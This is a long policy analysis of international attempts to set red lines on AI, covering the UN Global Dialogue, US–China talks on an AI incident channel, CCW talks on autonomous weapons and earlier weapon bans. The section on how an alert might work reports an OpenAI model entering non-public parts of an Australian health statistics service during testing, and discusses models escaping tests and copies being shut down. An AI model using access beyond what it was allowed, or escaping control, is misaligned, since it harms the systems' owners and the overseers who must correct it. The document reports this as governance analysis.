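In its first report, published shortly before the July meeting, the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or through misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, a dilemma that applies directly to red lines.

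The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had both signed the Global Call, but they declined to recommend any policy, saying this would politicise the panel's work. This was wise, because governments that dislike red lines would otherwise have had an easy reason to dismiss the evidence. But it also meant that the panel did not do what the campaign had hoped. The panel could still help without taking sides, for example by reporting which dangerous behaviours researchers can test for reliably. Its next planned briefs cover the environment, children's safety and how well different methods of governing AI work.

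### What governments said in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. This breadth is the forum's main strength, since 118 countries had no part in earlier international AI initiatives, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). The paper also notes that participants exchange views but do not negotiate, so the Dialogue cannot draft a treaty, and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget.

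Guterres named red lines as the second of his four priorities, after safety. He meant something different from the Beijing scientists and did not mention self-replication. His examples in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* are decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, where "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which no company would allow its AI to generate sexual images of children.

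Red lines also came up in the session on human rights. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes a discussion of how to turn human rights principles into concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines. Immediately after the Dialogue, digital rights groups and the UN human rights office held their own meeting on putting red lines into practice. Participants wanted people affected by AI to help decide where to draw the lines, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

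The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw governments and other participants converging on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging social, economic and ethical effects.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
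- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these is a prohibition. Global Partners Digital had asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome, and human rights groups had sent them a list, but red lines did not become a point of convergence.

Differences in priorities help explain why. Tanner and colleagues report that, during six months of consultations, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for countries of the Global South. A government without the computing power to train an advanced model has little reason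 to use its influence to push for rules on what such models may do.

Uruguay delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) for the G77, a large group of developing countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in it. Yet Uruguay's own statement referred to human rights law, which suggests the group left the subject out because its members disagree about it. *Dialogue as Governance* concludes that wider access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

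China has also been building its own organisation. At a conference in Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a way to share technology and help other countries build their own AI. Participants in the July expert discussion noted that no Western countries had joined, and they saw few clear commitments in it.

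The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. She lacked a minister's authority to make a political deal, and after Kratsios's speech in New Delhi nobody could have expected her to support global prohibitions.

The EU was in the best position to argue for red lines because its law already banned a list of AI uses. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its representative, Roberto Viola, said that European law intervenes only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable". He warned of a race to the bottom and offered to share Europe's experience, but he did not ask other governments to adopt the European bans. This may have been tactful at a first meeting, but it left human rights groups to argue for prohibitions without their most powerful potential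 ally.

A bargain between these positions is possible. Developing countries want money, computing power and training, and Guterres is preparing proposals for a global fund to provide them. Rules on what the most advanced models may do would restrict most of these countries very little, so they might support such rules in return for this help. But the countries that would have to pay for it include the ones that least want the rules.

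### New York and Switzerland in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. They are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit, could use this task to revive the thresholds that governments promised there.

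The New York meeting may be the last chance to agree on thresholds in the Dialogue, which has a mandate for only one more session. Governments could extend that mandate when they review the UN's wider agreement on digital policy at about the same time. The next AI summit, hosted by Switzerland, is due to follow in Geneva in 2027. Summit declarations do not need the support of every UN member, so a smaller group of governments could agree on thresholds there even if the New York meeting produced none.

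A ban on AI-generated sexual images of children has the best chance of becoming the first worldwide red line to come out of these meetings. The EU has already made it law, G7 leaders have promised to act against such images, and the Dialogue's co-chairs singled out children's safety as a point of agreement. Almost no government would want to oppose it. Self-replication is easier to define than many of the other proposed behaviours, and forbidding it would place little burden on developers, but it has no comparable support among governments, most of which came to Geneva to discuss other issues.

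## The talks between the United States and China

Limits on the most advanced AI models would restrict most governments little, but they would constrain the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. An understanding between the two would do more for the proposed red lines on advanced AI than another declaration by a hundred states that train no such models. It would do far less to limit attack drones or nudification sites, which people in dozens of countries can build.

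### Limits that a rival might escape

Both governments suspect that any restraint would help the other. In September 2026, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media described similar warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Amodei had argued that regulating the most advanced models would require cooperation with China, but he probably did not reassure Beijing by adding that China must not become the dominant AI power.

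This suspicion is hard to resolve in a forum of all states. The General Assembly can ask every state to accept the same limit, but it cannot assure the United States that China will comply, or China that the United States will. If the two governments negotiate directly, they can at least trade concessions, and each can stop if the other cheats.

### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

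In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the failure partly to who attended the talks. They want both governments to send senior officials together with genuine technical experts.

There was no second meeting. The only commitment of that period, the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, came from the two leaders six months after the first. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but little happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported. At that point, the White House had confirmed this only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

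### The September agreement, in two versions

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that issue.

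China's commerce ministry later said this round of trade talks included the countries' "first dialogue" on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That is presumably why both governments then promised a "next" exchange.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own account. The American column below is based on press reports that quote or summarise the White House fact sheet. The Chinese column is based on *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the ministry's separate account of the leaders' talks.

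| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes |
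| Human control of AI | Not in the press reports | A remark by Xi, not among the eight outcomes |
| Joint action against misuse | Not in the press reports | A remark by Xi, not among the eight outcomes |

The shared commitments are therefore the dialogue, the channel and a date. The difference in wording may be harmless, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. But if American officials took the term to mean only the most powerful systems, the two governments would have different ideas of what the channel covers.

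*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the statement that AI "must be kept under human control" among Xi's own remarks, not as a joint promise. The statement covers far more than the Lima sentence, which Biden and Xi both accepted, but it commits at most one government and doesn't define control.

China's list also includes an agreement between the two countries' armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum has little to do with AI but could matter in an AI crisis.

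Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

### What each side wanted from November

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

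Testing before release was the most ambitious item. If two governments compare how they test a model, they may eventually compare what result should stop its release. If they agreed on one, it would be the kind of threshold that governments promised in Seoul and never set. But Bessent spoke only of exchanging "best practices", and China's official summary did not mention testing.

Chinese officials said less in public. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, a foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been short in September and the details would have to wait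 for November.

The commentary suggested first defining what makes a risk "major", which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control, and similar terms. Officials would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side failed to report. If this reflects the government's position, China wanted a more demanding channel than anything Bessent described.

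### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Trump told NBC afterwards that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also told the summit that day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi again asked both countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra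 Leone, 2026).

Bessent claimed a more specific result. After returning to Washington, he told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If China confirmed this in the same words, it would be a broader commitment than the Lima sentence, because it would cover conventional war. For now it rests on an American minister's summary of a private conversation, and Xi's published remarks about human control do not mention military operations. The wording is also so loose that a general who approved an offensive by thousands of drones that picked their own targets would have been "involved" in launching it. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding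 rules on such weapons.

It is unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Either government could count the leaders' discussion as the promised exchange.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. AI may not be high on the agenda. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks both sides may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade.

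### How an alert might work

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would have to handle a similar incident if the computers belonged to a Chinese ministry.

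Someone, perhaps the company or the ministry, would first have to notice. The company would then need to tell the US government, while the ministry would see only an intruder on an American network. The agreement is between governments, and its published wording places no duty on developers.

American officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report. Bessent's original proposal covered national security events, and a model reading unpublished statistics might not qualify. But in the first few hours nobody would know how much the model had accessed. A high reporting threshold would delay the warning until the investigation was nearly over, while a low one could overwhelm the other side with reports of trivial faults. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the announcement did not settle which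 types of incident would be reported or what kind of notice would be given.

The two governments would also have to decide whom to call. Treasury and trade officials led the September talks, but a finance ministry seems poorly suited to receiving an urgent warning about a runaway program. The United States could use its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with the leading American developers. The center would need a Chinese counterpart with enough technical knowledge to understand the warning and enough authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats matching institutions in this way as a condition for effective cooperation.

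A useful warning would probably include when the model escaped its test, which computers it was using and what it had been trying to do. Each detail could help the recipient stop the model, but might also reveal to a rival how an American laboratory works or which security hole the model had found.

The recipient would then have to decide whether to believe the warning. A faulty test and a deliberate attack can leave the same traces, and a government that had ordered a break-in could use the channel to blame a rogue model. Christopher LaRoche of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argues that, without shared criteria or an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also describes the danger of misreading AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. A warning would help most if the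 two sides had already agreed what the recipient should do in the first hour, such as blocking the listed computers and holding off retaliation while both sides investigate.

These arrangements work only if both sides respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### A hotline is not arms control

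Many people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real link, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, was a pair of teleprinter lines. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, both governments used the link to explain their intentions, including those behind the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean.

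The hotline was a confidence-building measure, meant to keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. It did not limit either side's weapons, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for another two decades. Arms control restricts what each side may build, deploy or use, and often includes ways to check compliance. In AI, a confidence-building measure would require a government to report an escaped model, whereas arms control might forbid releasing any model that could escape.

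*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) puts the September agreement firmly in the first category. The agreement doesn't restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. This agreement is less famous than the hotline but is a closer parallel to the AI channel. The promise was workable because both governments knew what a nuclear detonation was and their own armed forces held all the weapons. American and Chinese officials have no equally clear idea of what counts as an AI incident, and private companies run most of the systems concerned. The AI channel therefore needs far more preparation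 than the Cold War examples suggest, even though it requires less than a treaty would.

### Preparing the ground for red lines, or replacing them

The case for optimism depends on small agreements leading to larger ones, and the Cold War offers only limited support for it. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but little of that was due to the hotline, because they had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

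A better argument is that an incident channel requires some of the same work as a red line. Officials need a definition of loss of control to decide when to report it, and a ban would need one too. Reports of real incidents would also show which definitions work. The Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, then perhaps moving on to AI that improves itself or escapes control. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

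Others want the talks to stay modest. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that officials exchange technical practices without negotiating over them, and would exclude export controls and open-source policy from the talks. They have a point, since the Geneva meeting turned into an argument about chips. But officials will not produce a red line if they never negotiate.

Sceptics would say that a friendly dialogue lets both governments look responsible without giving anything up. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times said Washington wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost" before the midterm elections in early November, and predicted that its policy of containing China would become more obvious afterwards. The commentator was partly right. The new chip restrictions came within two weeks of the vote, but Trump still travelled to Shenzhen and talked about guardrails.

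The talks probably aren't preventing a treaty, because the United States was already voting against far weaker texts at the UN. They look most useful for red lines on the behaviour of advanced AI, where governments lack shared definitions, tests and records of incidents. They may do some harm on autonomous weapons, where the September text in Geneva already contains a workable definition but the willingness to be bound is missing. A vague American–Chinese promise to keep a human "involved" would give both governments an easy reply to anyone asking for more.

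### What other governments can do about it

Australia has a strong interest in this channel because an American model has already broken into one of the Australian government's systems, but nothing in the published agreement entitles Australia to a warning. Other governments cannot see the alerts, help set the threshold or demand another round of talks if the United States and China stop meeting. They also bear some of the risk, because an escaped model could run on servers in Singapore or Frankfurt while the two countries argued over who had released it.

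Countries outside the talks have some influence. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models on its market to report serious incidents to its AI Office, so it could learn of an escape even if neither Washington nor Beijing told it. The two powers could also borrow its definition of a serious incident. Governments that host large data centres could agree on how to find and shut down escaped copies. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the talks should let more countries be heard. China has an interest in that, since many of those countries share its view of AI as mainly a matter of development. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that the United States would refuse.

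## Which states are in the room, and what absence costs them

The talks between the United States and China exclude every other government on purpose. Most forums on AI are open to far more states, but many stay away, or attend and say nothing. At recent sessions of the CCW's expert group, only about 50 countries spoke.

| Forum | Who belongs | States that attended | States that spoke or sent views | Who can block a decision |
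|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW annual meeting, November 2025 | 128 parties | 85 parties and 6 other states | None; there was no debate | Any party present |
| CCW expert group, 2026 | 128 parties | No figure | 49 in March; 53 by the last morning in September | Any party present |
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | 128 parties | No figure | 98 backed a treaty or were open to negotiating one | Any party present |
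| New York consultations on autonomous weapons, May 2025 | 193 UN members | 96 | 73 had sent written views in 2024 | Nobody; there was no decision to take |
| Geneva exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | 193 UN members | No figure | 31 had sent written views in 2025 | Nobody; there was no decision to take |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 193 UN members | 177 voted on each military AI text | No figure | No single state |
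| Security Council | 15 members | 15 | Other states may ask to speak | Any of the five permanent members |
| REAIM summit, February 2026 | Invited states | 85 | 35 endorsed the text | Nobody; each state decides for itself |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 193 UN members | 163 | No figure | Nobody; it negotiates no text |
| US–China AI talks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Either |

The Global Dialogue drew nearly twice as many countries as the REAIM summit, but it cannot draft a treaty. Far fewer countries are active in the CCW, which can draft one.

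The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN's advisory body on AI. In 2024 it looked at seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles of the OECD and the G20, and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only the G7 members belonged to all seven. Camelli and de Mooij still used the figure of 118 in January 2026, but more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a month later, and a count that included it would almost certainly be lower. The figure also measures only membership, which is a poor guide to influence.

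### From membership to the wording

The CCW's *Final report* (2025) lists 85 of the convention's 128 parties as attending the annual meeting in November 2025. Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the convention, also attended, as did five observer states. The 43 absent parties missed little, because the meeting was procedural and lasted half an hour. A long delegation list does not prove much interest either. The CCW's participants' list (2025) shows that Algeria registered officials from its ministries of justice, higher education and telecommunications even for this meeting.

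Absence costs more when the parties have something to decide, because a party that stays at home gives up its veto.

Many states that attend never speak. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts who spoke at the expert group's meetings. In March 2026, Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken that often.

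Of the 26 countries that spoke most in March, 13, or half, support a binding treaty, eight do not, and five have not declared a position. By comparison, about two-thirds of all states (130) have backed a treaty in general terms. The 26 include no African or Pacific island states. China is not among them either, but it can veto a text regardless of how often it speaks.

A small country can still influence the wording if it has people who know the subject. Austria, with nine million inhabitants, spoke more often than the United States. Ireland spoke against India's "designed to" wording, which the Group did not adopt.

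Observers are in a weaker position. Armenia attended the 2025 meeting as an observer, and in September 2026 it asked for the text to address transfers of autonomous weapons. It had good reason to care, since Azerbaijan had used Israeli-made loitering drones against Armenian forces in 2020. But as an observer, Armenia could only argue for a paragraph on transfers, while any party could have withheld its consent to a report without one.

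The chair usually has the most influence over the wording, because the chair writes the drafts and decides which objections to accommodate. Few governments have wanted the job lately. In September 2025, three of the CCW's regional groups reported that they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement eventually nominated a Ugandan ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day. The Eastern European group also gave up its turn to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference. The parties passed the turn to the Non-Aligned Movement, but a Swiss ambassador ended up presiding. Their reluctance is understandable, because Russia's dispute with the EU over observers had made these meetings miserable to run. But it meant that no developing country presided over the conference that settled the next mandate.

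### Why states stay away

Bruun and colleagues point out that every UN member has a mission in New York, but not all have one in Geneva, where the CCW meets. The lack of a local mission cannot be the whole explanation for absence, because only 96 states, about half of the UN's members, attended the 2025 consultations in New York.

A state can have a mission in Geneva and still have no one to send to a meeting, because two or three diplomats may have to cover trade, health, refugees and human rights as well as weapons. The expert group's spring session usually falls in early March, during the Human Rights Council's longest session of the year, and will do so again in 2027.

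States that send someone from the capital have to pay for the trip. The Arms Trade Treaty, which also holds its meetings in Geneva, sponsored 17 delegates to attend four days of working groups in March 2026, at an average of $4,053 each (Arms Trade Treaty, 2026). At that rate, bringing one delegate from each of the 43 parties missing in November 2025 to both of the expert group's 2027 sessions would cost about $349,000, almost exactly what the parties expect to pay for the sessions themselves. The actual cost would be lower because some of the 43 have missions in Geneva.

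The UN's shortage of money makes this harder. The CCW's parties agreed to hold their 2026 meetings "subject to available resources" and reminded one another to pay what they owed. They had to cancel the expert group's first session, planned for August 2017, because too many governments were behind on their payments.

But funding alone does not ensure that states attend. The Arms Trade Treaty's programme sponsored 81 delegates in its 2023 cycle, 63 in 2024 and 34 in 2025. It did not run out of money over that period, and the treaty's accounts show about $215,000 still available. Fewer governments may have applied, or they may have had nobody suitable to send.

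The shortage of specialists is clearest in the written views that states send to the UN. Fewer than half as many states sent views on other military uses of AI as sent views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. After a decade of talks, diplomats have arguments about autonomous weapons that they can reuse. To form a view on targeting software, a government needs advice from people who understand data, procurement and military planning, and many foreign ministries have none.

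Only Egypt and Turkey submitted national working papers to the expert group in 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Egypt is not a party to the convention. By then, most other states were commenting orally on the chair's draft, which they could do only by attending the meetings.

Some governments are never invited. The G7 has seven members and chooses its guests, only 28 countries signed the declaration from the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the REAIM organisers keep Russia out. Governments can agree faster in restricted meetings, which can also include companies that would say little in a UN meeting. The governments left out first see the text when others ask them to endorse it.

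Late, closed drafting excludes even people who have paid to travel to the talks. In September 2026 the expert group held no formal session on its last morning, and the Turkish delegate said that day that he hoped for a consensus report "later tonight", according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold recounts that in November the decisive changes were made behind closed doors between Friday afternoon and 3:30 on Saturday morning. UN interpreters rarely work through the night, and diplomats usually continue such sessions in English. A state's only delegate could have left on a Friday evening flight while the draft still included a commitment to negotiate a protocol, and been absent when it was removed.

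### How absent states have made themselves heard

Governments that cannot follow every session have often worked out a position with their neighbours. In February 2023, nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean joined a communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica, calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration that September, and members of the West African bloc ECOWAS issued a similar communiqué in Freetown in April 2024. Indo-Pacific governments compared views in Manila in December 2023.

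A regional text is useful to a small foreign ministry. Its diplomats can support a proposal in Geneva or New York by citing what their ministers have already accepted, without waiting for new instructions on a subject few officials at home follow.

Less than three months after the Belén meeting, 14 states submitted a complete draft protocol on autonomous weapons to the expert group. Nine were Latin American, and the others included Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Kazakhstan. The timing suggests the regional meeting helped, although several of these governments had wanted a treaty for years.

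Joint statements affect the count of supporters more directly. The statement Brazil delivered in favour of negotiating on the draft text had the support of 42 countries in September 2025 and 47 a year later. In March 2026 the African Group of parties declared its support for a binding instrument, and 26 countries backed negotiations on the text for the first time at that session, many of them probably through the Group's statement. By September the total had reached 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, and supporters of negotiating on this text could say for the first time that they were a majority of the convention's parties.

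Some states in that majority missed the November 2025 meeting. Of the 44 states that put their names to a working paper for it, 11 were absent, including Angola, Chile, Kiribati, Nauru and Uruguay.

Endorsing a text without attending the talks has two weaknesses. First, a group can speak for a member that disagrees. Burundi, an African party to the CCW, voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons three months before the African Group's statement. Second, the text can change after a state has endorsed it. The 76 states endorsed versions that existed between May 2025 and the start of the final session on 31 August 2026. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph against making or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons, and a government that had signed the joint statement but stayed at home could do nothing about it.

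Sponsorship helps people attend meetings, but on a very small scale. CCW (2022) reports that in July 2022 the convention's programme paid for one expert each from Niger, the Philippines and a regional organisation to attend each of two meetings on mines and explosive remnants. Someone who comes for one week learns a good deal but may then move to another post. In September 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute tried to shorten the learning time with four breakfast workshops on how the law applies to autonomous weapons in realistic situations. The workshops were open to every delegate already in Geneva.

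Online meetings are cheaper. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) describes one in January 2026 at which the chair explained his changes to the draft to observers, including states outside the convention. Camelli and de Mooij recommend hybrid sessions for the Global Dialogue, along with regional consultations, open written submissions and explicit targets for balance between participants. Hybrid drafting would also help in the CCW. When the crucial text appeared on the screen in Geneva at two in the morning, it was early afternoon in Nauru. But governments hold these sessions in private so that they can make concessions without an audience, and many would refuse to make them on a video call.

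### Does a wider room make a line last longer?

Camelli and de Mooij argue that inclusion and universal membership give the UN more legitimacy than the OECD and the G7, which can move faster on technical standards. If they are right, a limit that nearly all governments helped to adopt should be more likely to survive when one government changes its mind.

After the United States turned against texts on military AI, the General Assembly's majorities held, but endorsements at the smaller, invitation-only REAIM summits fell sharply. The type of forum may explain the difference, although governments also find it easier to repeat last year's General Assembly vote than to sign something new.

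Argentina is evidence that attending talks, and even helping to write a strict text, does not bind a country's next president. It was one of the 14 sponsors of the draft protocol in 2023. Its government changed that December, and in 2025 it abstained on both of the Assembly's resolutions on military AI. None of the other 13 sponsors voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained, so Argentina may be an exception, but most of those governments have little to lose from a ban.

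Another problem with the evidence is that texts that commit states to very little attract the most supporters and are also the easiest to keep supporting. If the New Delhi declaration, which limited nothing, is still popular in ten years, it will not be because so many states supported it at the start.

Governments can also keep supporting a limit without obeying it. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted the sentence against mass surveillance, and several of them still practise mass surveillance. The record so far suggests that wide participation can sustain support for a text after a major power abandons it. Nobody yet knows whether governments that helped to draft a limit on AI obey it for longer than those that only voted for it, because the texts are too recent and hardly any government has had to give up much to comply with them.

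### Do states without advanced AI matter?

A sceptic could argue that adding more of these states would add signatures but change little else. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency that Camelli and de Mooij cite. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. On this view, one of those countries would give up nothing by promising not to train a dangerous model, and the promise would make nobody safer.

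The CCW is the sceptic's best evidence. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in November, but they could not overcome objections from Russia and the United States, and another 20 would probably not have changed the result.

States without advanced AI would matter more under majority voting. Mexico didn't need advanced AI to bring the use of AI in nuclear command before the General Assembly, and Russia then had to explain its objections in public.

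The sceptic's argument is weakest for technologies that are cheap to copy. A country can buy attack drones, face recognition cameras or a nudification app without training a model itself. It can also refuse to buy them, stop its companies from reselling them or prosecute people who misuse them. For red lines on these technologies, dozens of importing countries may matter as much as one more AI laboratory.

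For autonomous weapons, which states join matters more than how many. Iran, whose drones Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers, has never joined the CCW. Its membership would do more for a rule on attack drones than ten more signatures from countries that neither make nor export them, but it would also give Iran a veto over the rule.

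## What earlier weapon bans show about which prohibitions last

Limits on AI are too recent to show how long governments will obey them, but several weapon bans have records of 30 years or more. Some have inspectors, some don't include the main military powers as members, and some cover weapons that armies hardly wanted. Comparing them helps separate the possible reasons a ban lasts.

### Blinding lasers: an easy sacrifice

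In October 1995, the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) calls this the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it on the battlefield. The parties adopted the ban by consensus, in the same forum that failed to agree on treaty negotiations in November 2026.

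Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding laser weapons in 1986, when most governments thought they were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. In January 1995, the United States was still the only delegation that opposed having any protocol.

That spring, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair and claimed in a leaflet that it could injure an enemy soldier's eyes. An American firm was about to make a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Governments could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as a distant problem. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American lasers in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. The Pentagon changed its policy three weeks before the conference and cancelled the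 rifle laser in October.

The ban on blinding lasers is narrow and still allows laser range-finders and lasers that only dazzle. Ten states also wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require verification, so the protocol covers only use and transfer. Michael Matheson, a former head of the US delegation, told a UNODA webinar in 2022 that the narrow scope had helped persuade reluctant states.

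No army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since. This is only partly because of the law, since an army that can shoot a soldier gains little from blinding him instead, and the United States kept every laser it considered vital. But the case shows that negotiation by consensus can produce a ban when a leading producer changes its position, and that domestic pressure can bring about such a change within months.

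### Biological and chemical weapons: what inspectors add

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft included on-site verification, which the United States and the Soviet Union removed. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention.

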